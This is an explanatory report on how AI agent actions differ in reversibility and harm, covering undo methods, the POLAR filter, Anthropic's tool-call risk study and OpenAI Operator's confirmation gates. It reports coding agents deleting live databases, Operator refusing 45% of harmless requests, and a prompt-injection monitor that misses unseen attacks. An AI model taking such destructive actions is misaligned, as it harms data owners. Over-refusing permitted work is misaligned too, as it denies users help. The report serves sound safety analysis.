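The finer classes didn't spare users many prompts either, since both rules would have interrupted a harmless run about 1.6 times on average. Backups can move file edits into R1, but when the researchers simulated this for additions to the end of a file, it removed one of the 1,904 approval points in the harmless runs. Most of the writes in these benchmarks were actions like bookings, orders and messages, which a saved copy of a file can't undo.

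In the replay, the researchers also counted later calls as if the first pause had changed nothing, although a real user might have refused and ended the task.

### Undoing a mistake can erase someone else's work

Restoring even a perfect snapshot can do damage if someone else has made changes since it was taken. In another experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, and sometimes added a later edit to represent a colleague's legitimate work. They then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit on four versions of the file, and the results were the same for every version.

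| Situation | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and keeps the current file | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and keeps the current file | Stops and keeps the current file |

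Restoring the whole file always satisfied the planning definition, because it returned the file to its state before the agent changed it. But this was wrong whenever a colleague had edited the file since, because it erased their edits too. A test that only compares the restored file with the original would still pass.

The same thing happened in a database. Removing a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later, and left the database looking just as it had at the start. In Git, a colleague had made a commit (a saved set of changes) after the agent's, so the standard undo command took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place.

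*EvoUndo* (2026) found the problem on a larger scale in agents that modify their own software. The researchers tried to undo one change while keeping a later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tasks because it also erased the later change. Restoring only the values that the first change had touched succeeded in all 300 when the later change affected a different part of the system, and in 159 when both changes affected the same part.

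A safer undo therefore has to check for later changes, and sometimes has to stop and leave the decision to a person. It also helps if the undo can itself be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system for agents that keeps the abandoned versions after it goes back to an earlier one. Users can review those versions and restore them if going back was a mistake.

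### POLAR: blocking actions that have no way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter for agents. Unlike the five classes, which only sort calls, the filter looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. It searches notes, written by people, on how each tool in a domain relates to possible remedies, and blocks the action if it finds no sequence of steps that would undo it well enough.

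Each note uses one of five relations. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how confident its author is in the note.

| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| inverse_of | Another tool exactly undoes the action | w |
| bounded_reversibility | The action can undo itself while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| compensates | Another tool undoes the action at a named loss | w × (1 − loss) |
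| irreversibly_consumes | The action uses up something that nobody can replace, such as a single-use certificate | 0 |
| external_side_effect | The action reaches outside the system, such as by sending an email | 0 |

The score for a whole sequence is the lowest score of any step. POLAR blocks the agent if the result is below 0.80.

Suppose an agent wants to change a seat preference, book a hotel and email the itinerary to a client, and the notes all have a weight of 1. Another tool can set the seat preference back exactly, so that step scores 1.0. Cancelling the hotel loses 15% of the price, so the booking scores 1 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.85. The email scores 0. The sequence scores min(1.0, 0.85, 0) = 0, and POLAR blocks it. Without the email, it would score 0.85 and go ahead.

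Taking the minimum means that one irreversible step lowers the score, however many harmless steps accompany it. But it doesn't account for small losses accumulating. Ten hotel bookings, each with a 15% cancellation fee, score 0.85, the same as one booking, though cancelling all ten would cost ten times as much. POLAR calculates a total loss, but uses it only to choose between undo sequences that have already passed.

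The 0.80 threshold greatly affects the results in some domains. Kang and colleagues examined 996 logged decisions for which POLAR had found at least one possible undo sequence. In the airline domain, every decision had a sequence that reached 0.50, but only 36.6% had one that reached 0.80. In retail, every decision had a sequence that reached 0.80.

In tests of six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, average task reward (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose with POLAR in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The clearest gains were for the four weaker models on airline tasks, where Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 0.291 to 0.473. The two strongest models did worse with it in five of their six combinations, and Qwen3.5 27B fell from 0.660 to 0.541 on airline tasks.

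This may be because the calls POLAR blocked in the shop were mostly to process returns, exchanges and cancellations, which the notes classed as reaching outside the system. Customers often ask for these, so an agent that can't process a return will fail many of its tasks regardless of how careful it is.

It is also unclear whether the search for remedies helped. One version used only the inverse_of relation, which no airline tool had, so the filter blocked almost every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. The results are too close to rank, and weaker agents may have gained simply from being stopped more often.

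Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the study can't show how many of those blocks prevented harm.

### The agent's context and the world

An assistant may appear to have undone an action when it has only lost the record of it. Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into its context, which is the text and information the model works from, and the state of the world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but the agent can restore the world only if its actions are reversible.

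If a developer restarts an agent from a checkpoint saved before a payment, the context no longer mentions the payment, but the money has still left the account. The agent may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi point to ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects so that a restarted agent doesn't repeat them. Some systems do the opposite and restore the environment while keeping the context. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a rollback tool that restores an earlier state and keeps a lesson about what went wrong.

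Zhai and colleagues focus mainly on users who change their minds partway through a task. They sort actions into those that leave the world unchanged, which they call idempotent, and those that are reversible, compensable or irreversible. Changing course carries no penalty after an idempotent action and usually a small one after a reversible action. After a compensable action the penalty is unavoidable, and after an irreversible one the agent can't fully meet the new request. They present this as a formal result, though it follows almost directly from the definitions.

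In the main experiment, agents planned events, arranged travel or published reports with simulated tools. The user changed the instructions just after the agent had taken a compensable or irreversible step. For example, the agent might have sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead. Agents that undid only the work from the first conflicting step onwards discarded 0.78 steps on average, while those that started again discarded 11.41. An AI judge scored the two groups' results about the same, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5.

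The researchers also propose a number that developers can calculate before the agent starts. The reversibility ratio of a task is

ρ = (tools that change nothing + reversible tools) ÷ all available tools

If an agent has five search tools, one drafting tool, one booking tool and one payment tool, and only the last two can take actions that aren't fully reversible, the ratio of fully reversible tools to all tools is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. This ratio is easy to calculate, but a developer could raise it to 14 ÷ 16 = 0.875 by adding eight more search tools, without making the payment tool any less dangerous.

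Zhai and colleagues derive a minimum number of compensable or irreversible actions from the ratio, but this minimum holds only if the agent uses such tools at least in proportion to their share of the list. An agent might instead search 50 times and pay once. The experimental support is also uneven. The gap in quality between their method and an agent that had the new instruction from the start was only 0.19 points when every tool was harmless or reversible, and 0.77 at a ratio of 0.75. It then narrowed to 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25, although the theory suggests it should have widened.

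### The same action in different circumstances

A coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single call also removed the backups stored with it and caused a 30-hour outage. PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, at first seemed unable to recover anything. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

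On the day of the deletion, PocketOS would reasonably have called it irreversible. It turned out to be R3, because someone at another company could reverse it. Restoring the data didn't give customers back the 30 hours they had lost. If the deletion had been delayed and PocketOS could have canceled it without outside help, the same call might have been a minor annoyance.

Others have been less lucky. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer whose agent deleted a live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season and months of work. All three agents deleted something, but a label on the delete tool would not have shown which victims would get their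 data back.

Much smaller differences, such as the browser or the type of text field, can also affect whether an action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web form, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. In the versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored text in a formatted editor, though the researchers didn't try other recovery methods. Their registry labels closing a tab R3 in all of these cases.

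These results suggest that an action's reversibility can vary, depending on whether a backup exists, how much time has passed, who has the authority to restore it and who has seen the change. The classification therefore lets a developer lower a tool's class for a particular product with a written reason, but never for a disclosure. Before launch, the developer can test whether a deletion is reversible by having the assistant delete a dummy record and then trying to recover it. No such test can show whether a customer will open an email sent by mistake before anyone notices.

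## Consequence: how much harm an action can do, and why irreversibility adds to it

An action's severity is the amount of harm it does if it turns out to be wrong. A consequential action is one that could do serious harm, whether or not anyone can undo it. A developer could therefore know which of its assistant's actions a user can undo and still not know how much harm any of them could do.

Severity and reversibility vary separately, and all four combinations occur.

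| | Someone can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm** | The assistant archives a newsletter the user wanted to read | The assistant tells a friend that the user is running five minutes late, when the user is on time |
| **Serious harm** | The assistant switches off a clinic's online booking system for an afternoon | The assistant emails a patient's test results to a stranger |

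An assistant can safely archive newsletters on its own, and it clearly shouldn't email test results without checking the address. The other two cases are less obvious. Nobody can unsend a message that the friend has already read, so it falls into R4, the strictest class in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, along with the test results, even though the worst outcome is that the friend also turns up five minutes late.

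Staff can turn the clinic's booking system back on in seconds, with every record intact. By then some patients may have given up on getting an appointment that week. Undoing the action stops further harm, but it doesn't make up for the harm already done. The same was true when PocketOS recovered its database after a 30-hour outage. A minute without online booking would hardly matter, so the severity of a reversible action depends partly on how quickly someone notices it.

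### Four powers compared

Most of the concern about assistants that act involves four powers: sending messages, spending money, deleting data and changing external systems. Each covers both harmless and disastrous actions, so the grades below are ranges.

| Power | Severity of a mistake | Scale | Who bears the harm | Ease of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send messages | Trivial to very serious, depending on the content | One recipient or a whole mailing list | The user, the recipients and anyone the message is about | Some apps allow a short recall; otherwise none once someone has read it |
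| Spend money | Minor to serious, but a spending limit can cap it | Usually one account | Mostly the user, sometimes the seller | Often possible at a cost for purchases; hard for cryptocurrency and many transfers |
| Delete data | Trivial if another copy exists, very serious if not | One file or a whole database | The owner of the data and anyone who relies on it | Easy from a trash folder or backup; otherwise often impossible |
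| Change external systems | Trivial to very serious, depending on the system | Everyone who uses the system | Often people who have never used the assistant | The setting is often easy to change back, but its effects in the meantime are not |

Spending money is the easiest of the four to contain. If a developer caps purchases at £50 a week, the user can lose about £50 in a bad week. Messages have no comparable limit, because a single sentence can reveal a secret or accept a contract.

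The last column of the table can change while a task is under way. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues held workshops with 12 experts on the effects of actions in mobile apps for *From Interaction to Impact* (2024). The participants found reversibility much more complicated than the researchers had assumed in their first draft. For example, a customer can cancel an order before it ships but has to return the goods afterwards. Even a successful reversal can leave traces, such as a confirmation email or an entry in a document's editing history.

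The workshops also led the researchers to add a category for effects on other people, who might receive sensitive information that they can't "unsee". The category matters for any safeguard that relies on the user's approval, because users can accept a risk to their own bank balance but can't accept one on behalf of a colleague whose medical details are in the email.

Large-scale harm can come from one action or from many. Security engineers call how far the damage from a failure can spread its "blast radius", and Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, treats this separately from whether an agent has read-only or write access. A small error can also repeat across many users. *How are AI agents used?* points out that many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model can appear in every product built on it. It also considers more dramatic possibilities,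 such as many financial agents withdrawing money from a bank at once, but describes such harms as mostly theoretical so far.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists have an argument for why a developer should consider whether an action can be reversed as well as how much harm it could do. They first developed it for decisions about land.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered irreversible development of land when its value if left undeveloped is still uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Both found that developing the land immediately has a hidden drawback, because people lose the chance to use what they learn later.

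The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a planner could clear for farming. The planner knows what the farm would earn, but won't learn until after one period whether the forest contains something valuable, such as useful genetic material. Clearing the forest at that point brings a total of 140 either way, while keeping it brings 320 if it is valuable and 60 if it isn't.

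Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. A planner who learns the answer before choosing gets 320 half the time and 140 the other half, or 230 on average. A planner who must choose in advance does best by keeping the forest, for an average of (320 + 60) ÷ 2 = 190. The chance to learn first is worth 40. A planner who clears the forest at the start gives up this chance, because the forest won't come back if it turns out to have been valuable.

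Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes this value as

option value = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

B₂ is the benefit in the second period, either without development (0) or with it (1). θ is the unknown fact, and E is the average over its possible values. The first term is the benefit when the planner learns θ before choosing, and the second is the benefit when the planner chooses first. The difference can't be negative, because a planner who learns θ first can still make the choice they would have made without it.

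As Fisher explains, the result doesn't depend on risk aversion. A planner who cares only about the average outcome should still be willing to give something up for the chance to learn. But waiting has option value only if new information might come to light.

The original result covers all-or-nothing choices, which include most tool calls, such as sending an email. The size of the effect varies widely in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than properly valuing the ordinary costs and benefits. In a survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvements. These results don't support giving reversible actions a fixed bonus.

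### When asking first is worth the trouble

An assistant can't usually wait a year for more information, but it can ask the user. Suppose its next action has a 0.8 probability of being right, which would be worth 10 to the user, and a 0.2 probability of being wrong. Asking first takes time and attention worth 1 to the user and always reveals a mistake, in which case the assistant does nothing. If the assistant acts without asking, the user has to undo any mistake and loses u by doing so.

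- Asking first yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7.
- Acting, then undoing any mistake, yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × u = 8 − 0.2u.

Asking is better than acting only if 7 is more than 8 − 0.2u, where u is the loss from undoing a mistake, so u must be greater than 5. Acting yields 7.8 if u is 1, which is better than asking, but only 4 if u is 20, which is worse.

The term u has to include any harm done before the user undoes the mistake, such as the clinic's lost afternoon. If nobody can undo the action, u is the full harm of living with the result, which is how irreversibility adds to consequence. A wrong setting might do enormous harm if it stayed in place for a year, but if the user can find and correct it within a minute, the user loses only that minute.

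The mistaken message about being late has a u well below 5, so the assistant should just send it, even though nobody can take it back. Once u is right, adding a further penalty for irreversibility would count the same loss twice.

The threshold of 5 is the cost of asking divided by the probability of a mistake, 1 ÷ 0.2. If the assistant were right 99% of the time, the threshold would be 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. A more reliable assistant should therefore ask less often about small purchases, but it should still ask before an action that would do 10,000 worth of harm if it were a mistake.

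All of this assumes that the user spots the mistake when asked. If the user spots only half of the mistakes, the rest go ahead and someone has to undo them later. Asking then yields 7 − 0.1u, so it is worthwhile only if u is greater than 10. If the user approves everything without reading it, asking lowers the value by 1 and prevents no mistakes, however disastrous the action might be. A developer whose users do this needs a different safeguard, such as not giving the assistant the tool.

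The other assumption is that when the assistant doesn't ask, someone notices the mistake in time to undo it. If the loss from undoing a mistake is only 2, acting yields 7.6 and seems better than asking, which yields 7. But if one mistake in ten goes unnoticed until it is too late, and the loss is then 50, the average loss per mistake rises to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8. Acting then yields only 8 − 0.2 × 6.8 = 6.64, so asking is better.

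One expert in Zhang and colleagues' workshops made a mistake like this when she accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app. She didn't notice right away, and the change had a lasting effect on her progress. The researchers also describe a phone app that fails to turn off a garden watering system, a failure the owner might discover only from the water bill.

Agents can make mistakes harder to notice. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that an agent usually fills a gap in its instructions silently, without recording what it didn't know or what it assumed. Later steps then build on the guess. Asked to "give Sarah a bonus", an agent might choose the wrong Sarah, pay her, and notify the finance team. Correcting the choice alone would have been easy, but now the payment and the notification also have to be corrected, and the wrong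 Sarah may already have read about the bonus.

They also argue that people should set by policy which actions are high-impact, and tie this to specific tools, rather than let the model infer it from the wording of a request. In the example, this means that someone other than the assistant estimates u. This seems a sensible precaution, since a model that has misunderstood the task may also misjudge the harm, though a policy tied to a tool can't easily distinguish a £5 bonus from a £50,000 one unless it also takes the amount into account.

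### Delay can be irreversible too

An assistant can lose an option while it waits for an answer. If it finds the last seat on a flight at two in the morning and asks a user who is asleep, the seat may be gone by breakfast. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues more generally that delay often reduces the benefits of an action gradually and sometimes means missing the opportunity entirely.

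This can greatly change the result. If waiting reduces the value of a right action from 10 to 4, asking yields 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 2.2. Acting without asking is then better unless the harm from a mistake would exceed 29. Waiting can also do harm. If an assistant discovers that a company's customer files are visible to the public, the longer it waits for permission, the more time strangers have to copy them.

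The OECD chapter addresses the same objection in climate policy. Postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. The chapter's answer is to include both losses in the comparison instead of treating delay as the neutral choice, though it acknowledges that this is harder when the probabilities are unknown.

That reply defends the argument about options, but it doesn't justify a rule that an assistant should always pause before irreversible actions. Users can avoid some of the conflict by giving instructions in advance, such as permission to book any seat under £200. Sometimes the assistant can also keep the opportunity open with a reversible step, such as reserving a hotel room with free cancellation.

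There is still some reason to favour pausing when the estimates are poor. A missed flight mostly harms the user, who chose to have the assistant ask, whereas a disclosure may harm someone who had no say in how the user set up the assistant.

### What a million tool calls show

The example uses invented numbers, and until recently there was little evidence of how often agents take irreversible or harmful actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is one of the few attempts to measure this in real use. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public API for its Claude models. Only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

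Claude estimated the risk of each call on a scale from 1, for actions with no consequences if something goes wrong, to 10, for actions that could cause substantial harm. It also rated autonomy from 1 to 10, with higher scores when the agent seemed to be working independently of human instructions. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group. The last column below applies the test for write access and isn't part of Anthropic's analysis.

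| Group of calls | Mean risk | Mean autonomy | Main action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 | Read |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 | Write |
| Trading cryptocurrency autonomously | 2.2 | 7.7 | Write |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 | Write |
| Checking that systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 | Read |

Retrieving medical records has the highest risk score of these five, although it is a read. Sending meeting reminders is a write, and arguably as irreversible as sending any other email, but its score is less than half as high. These groups were selected from the extremes, so they can't show how closely risk follows write access overall. Still, a review based on write access alone would miss at least one kind of action that a grader considered relatively risky.

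The score for cryptocurrency trades is surprisingly low, given that they can lose money quickly and are hard to reverse. One possible reason is that some of the trades weren't real. Anthropic can't tell whether anyone executed them, and it believes many of the calls in its riskiest groups came from security tests. The highest-scoring group it lists, at 6.0, involved hiding ways to steal access keys inside ordinary-looking software.

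*How are AI agents used?* instead grades stakes by matching each tool to an occupation and using a US government survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Scores run from 0 to 100, and anything above 75 counts as high-stakes. Tools for financial trading are high-stakes, and tools for building websites are medium-stakes. The method doesn't rely on a model to judge how dangerous an action is, but it gives a £10 trade and a £10 million trade the same grade because the same occupation handles both.

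Anthropic treats its scores as useful for comparing actions, not as absolute measurements. Claude used its general judgement, without fixed criteria for each level, and could have scored actions too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues found that the language models they tested in 2024 tended to overestimate the impact of actions in mobile apps, but newer models may not share this tendency. A model scoring a deletion may also lack information about whether a backup exists.

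The 0.8% figure is also lower than it would be for many other kinds of assistant. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and programmers can often restore an edited file. Coding tasks also involve long series of calls, so they make up a larger share of a sample of calls than of a sample of tasks. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels, by contrast, about a fifth of tools are classed as irreversible. Agents may use such tools less often than others, or the two studies may define irreversibility differently.

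Anthropic also judged each call without being able to follow the whole task. If one call in 125 is irreversible, and such calls are spread evenly, a task with 50 calls has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one. But they probably cluster in certain tasks, such as customer service, so most tasks would have none and others would have several. Judging calls one at a time also misses harm that comes only from a combination of calls, as when an agent reads private data and then sends it out.

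### Three ways to grade an agent's effects

Researchers and regulators have proposed several schemes that cover more than whether an agent can write. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents by their autonomy, goal complexity, the range of tasks they can handle, and efficacy, which is their ability to affect the environment. Efficacy depends on how much control the agent has and how much that environment matters to people, and the paper combines these two factors in a matrix from E.0 to E.5.

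| Environment | Agent only observes | Agent has limited control | Agent has substantial control | Agent has nearly full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, for example by advising a doctor, while in a physical one it handles objects directly. The matrix adds degrees of power to the write-access test, so an agent that can change one record and an agent that runs a power station would receive very different grades, even though both have write access.

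The matrix is less suitable for an assistant that works online. When such an assistant transfers money through a bank's software, no person stands between the action and its effect, and the assistant doesn't touch any physical object. The matrix also gives a zero, the lowest grade, to every agent that only observes, including an assistant that reads medical records. A simple test for write access would also give that assistant the lowest grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as initial guidance and suggest that others could add speed, scale and reversibility.

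Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) covers more of these factors in its guidance for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates the severity of a failure from its likelihood. Five factors affect severity:

- how much error the use case can tolerate
- whether the agent has access to sensitive data
- whether it can reach external systems
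- whether it can write as well as read, and how wide a range of actions it can take
- how easily someone can reverse its changes

IMDA treats write access as only part of one factor, and reversibility as a separate factor. A read-only assistant could still receive a high rating because of the data it can access. IMDA also recognises that a change may be hard to reverse because it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale, even if the software has an undo button. But IMDA doesn't assign weights to the factors, so two careful reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same feature.

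One of its case studies describes how Dayos, a business software company, used similar questions to decide which internal IT requests an agent could handle alone. Dayos scored every type of request by severity, reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, had low severity and were fully reversible, so the agent handles them without an engineer. Another 30%, such as corrections to links between systems, need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and software releases.

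The question about human review is a useful addition, since requiring a check achieves little if nobody has time to do it properly. But each of the three tiers pairs lower severity with greater reversibility, and the published descriptions don't explain how to classify a trivial action that nobody can undo or a serious one that staff can undo easily. The treatment of password resets is also open to question. Waghmare and Sufi place changes to credentials in R3, where the assistant should ask every time. If an impostor requests the reset and reads private files, changing the password again won't make those files private again.

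Zhang and colleagues graded individual actions instead of whole agents. Their taxonomy has ten categories, including effects on the user and on others, reversibility, side effects of undoing the action, how long the impact lasts, and whether the user can check that the action worked. They asked 15 people to record actions in real apps that they wouldn't want an AI agent to take on its own. Trained annotators then rated each action's overall impact by how much control they would want over it:

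- minimal, if the agent could go ahead without asking
- moderate, if they would want to confirm the action or see a summary first
- significant, if they would want to step in themselves

Of the 209 usable recordings, the annotators rated 23.9% significant, 49.3% moderate and 26.8% minimal. They also rated samples from two existing collections of app tasks, where only 7.8% and 1.9% of actions were moderate or higher. Those collections consist mostly of browsing and searching, so an agent could do very well on them without facing an action that a user would worry about.

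The first two annotators agreed on the overall impact of an action 95% of the time, but on its reversibility only 55.5% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the number of options, since there were three levels of impact and five of reversibility. Even so, the two trained annotators often disagreed about what it would take to undo an action when looking at the same screens, and this is a reason not to assume that reversibility is more objective than severity in a risk review.

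Their agreement on impact also needs careful interpretation, because the ratings measure how much control people want. That is close to what a developer needs to know when deciding whether the assistant should ask. The ratings are less useful for deciding what to tell the public, since people may be comfortable with an action only because they don't know what it can do. One of the researchers' examples of delayed harm is a screenshot, which feels harmless to take but can include the user's credit card details and stay on the phone.

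## Confirmation gates in Operator and ChatGPT agent

When OpenAI built Operator, it had to turn judgements about harm and reversibility into rules for when the agent should stop. These rules apply to both tasks and actions. A task is what the user asks for, such as buying shoes, and an action is a step the model takes along the way, such as pressing the button that places the order. The agent can refuse a task before starting it, or accept the task and stop for approval before a particular action.

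| Treatment | OpenAI's examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Free action | Searching for shoes, going to the checkout page | Carries on |
| Confirmation | Completing a purchase, sending an email, deleting a calendar event | Stops and asks the user |
| Watch mode | Working on an email site | Pauses if the user stops watching |
| Refusal | Trading stocks, banking transactions, high-stakes decisions | Declines the task |

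Watch mode depends on the website rather than the action. On an email site, it pauses Operator whenever the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. The user sees a warning that the site handles sensitive data and can either keep the task paused or resume monitoring it. The confirmation rule still applies, so a user who has watched Operator write an email should also get a chance to stop Operator from sending it.

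OpenAI didn't publish the thresholds that determine which actions Operator refuses and which it asks the user to confirm, but its examples suggest that it gave more weight to severity than to reversibility. Operator refuses to buy shares but only asks the user to confirm before it sends an email, even though the user could sell the shares again, perhaps at a loss, and couldn't take back an email once someone had read it.

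### Deleting the GitHub notifications

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to delete every email under the "GitHub Notifications" label in Gmail. Operator searches for the label and selects the messages. Before deleting anything, it tells the user that it has selected all the emails in the label and asks, "Should I proceed?"

The user has already asked for the deletion, so the question mainly guards against a mistake in carrying it out. Operator might have picked the wrong label, or the label might contain something the user had forgotten. The example's screenshot shows GitHub notifications and an email about a team meeting, with two messages selected. Someone who reads only the question won't learn how many messages Operator is about to delete, or whether the meeting email is one of them.

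OpenAI had Operator ask for confirmation before deleting Gmail messages, even though Gmail usually moves them to the trash, where the user could probably recover them. OpenAI says its general aim is for the model to ask before finalising "actions that affect the state of the world". This is close to the definition of write access, but OpenAI's examples are all more consequential than adding shoes to a basket.

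### What enforces the gate

Operator requests the user's approval for some clicks because OpenAI trained it to. The same model chooses each click and determines whether it needs approval, so it may skip the request if it misclassifies the click. OpenAI's list of safeguards doesn't include a separate program that blocks every purchase until the user agrees.

Such a program would be difficult to build for an agent that works through screenshots. A call to a tool named "send_email" is easy to intercept, but a click could place an order or close an advertisement, and software would have to interpret the page to distinguish the two.

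Some of Operator's other safeguards run outside the model. OpenAI blocks certain websites, and watch mode can pause the agent even when the model would have continued. A separate monitor checks the screen for prompt injections and pauses the agent when it flags a possible one. It caught all but one of 77 attempts from OpenAI's testing sessions and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. After one session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the share of attacks the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. OpenAI can update the monitor quickly, but it may miss an attack that its developers haven't seen.

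For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI added a limit outside the model by restricting the terminal to GET requests for images and certain datasets, which made terminal access nearly read-only. The agent could still buy things and send messages in the browser, where OpenAI again relied on training to make it ask for confirmation. Watch mode also covered the browser, and it stayed on for the rest of the task once the agent had entered a sensitive site, such as a bank or an email account.

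### Thirteen errors in a hundred tasks

To find out how often Operator made mistakes, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI described the other five as "to some degree, irreversible or possibly severe":

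- an email sent to the wrong recipient
- two cases of email labels wrongly removed in bulk
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

These five errors have little in common except that they are worse than the other eight. The user can correct the medication reminder in seconds, but may not notice the wrong date until after missing a dose. The wrong dinner is hard to return but does little harm. Restoring the labels could take hours if nobody recorded which messages had them.

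OpenAI then tested the finished model on 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. On a separate set of artificial examples, it refused 94% of the tasks it was supposed to decline. OpenAI said that confirmations had reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%.

The 90% figure is hard to check, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at it. A rough calculation shows what would have to be true. Suppose the agent asks before a share r of its serious mistakes, and the user notices and stops a share c of the mistakes they are shown. Out of five serious mistakes per 100 tasks, the number that still go through is

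remaining mistakes = 5 × (1 − r × c)

With r at 0.92, the agent fails to ask about 0.4 of the 5 mistakes (5 × 0.08). It shows the user the other 4.6. If the user stops half of those, 2.3 go through, so 2.7 mistakes go through in total.

| Share of shown mistakes the user stops | Serious mistakes left per 100 tasks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.4 | 92% |
| 90% | 0.86 | 83% |
| 75% | 1.55 | 69% |
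| Half | 2.7 | 46% |
| None | 5 | 0% |

If users are shown 92% of the mistakes, they would have to stop about 98% of those (0.90 ÷ 0.92) for the risk to fall by 90%. OpenAI's claim therefore assumes very attentive users, but OpenAI reports no test of how real users responded to Operator's questions.

The calculation is generous in other ways. It assumes that all five mistakes fall into categories where the agent should ask, but removing a label might not. It also assumes that the agent asks as often when it has made a mistake as when it hasn't, and that the question reveals the mistake. "Shall I save the reminder?" would not reveal a wrong date. The starting figure is also uncertain, since five serious errors in 100 tasks are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

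### ChatGPT agent's scores

Six months later, OpenAI published results from similar tests of ChatGPT agent and two versions of Operator, one built on GPT-4o and the other on the newer o3.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before relevant actions of all kinds | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| Asks before editing permissions, as on a shared document | 100.0% | – | – |
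| Asks before sending high-stakes messages | 99.9% | – | – |
| Asks before completing financial transactions | 100.0% | – | – |
| Avoids sharing sensitive data by mistake | 8 of 8 | – | – |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89.0% | 92% | 98% |

OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures turned out to be errors in the test. If half of the apparent failures were test errors, the true figure would be 95.5%.

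The agent asked for confirmation most reliably where a mistake would do the most harm, as it should if confirmations are graded by consequence. But eight manual tests on data sharing are too few to support much confidence. An agent that leaked data in 30% of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of passing all eight.

The refusal score is the weakest result. ChatGPT agent didn't properly refuse 11% of the high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 2% for the o3 version of Operator. The agent may still have asked before moving any money, but a confirmation can't replace a refusal, because OpenAI wants the agent to decline these tasks even when the user wants them. A user who has just requested a transfer will also normally approve it.

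### What OpenAI didn't report

Confirmation recall measures how often an agent asks when it should, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and only one needs approval. If the agent also asks at 5% of the other steps, the user gets about two needless questions for every useful one. Neither 2025 system card includes a rate for needless questions. OpenAI did measure the equivalent problem for refusals. Operator refused 45% of a standard set of harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o.

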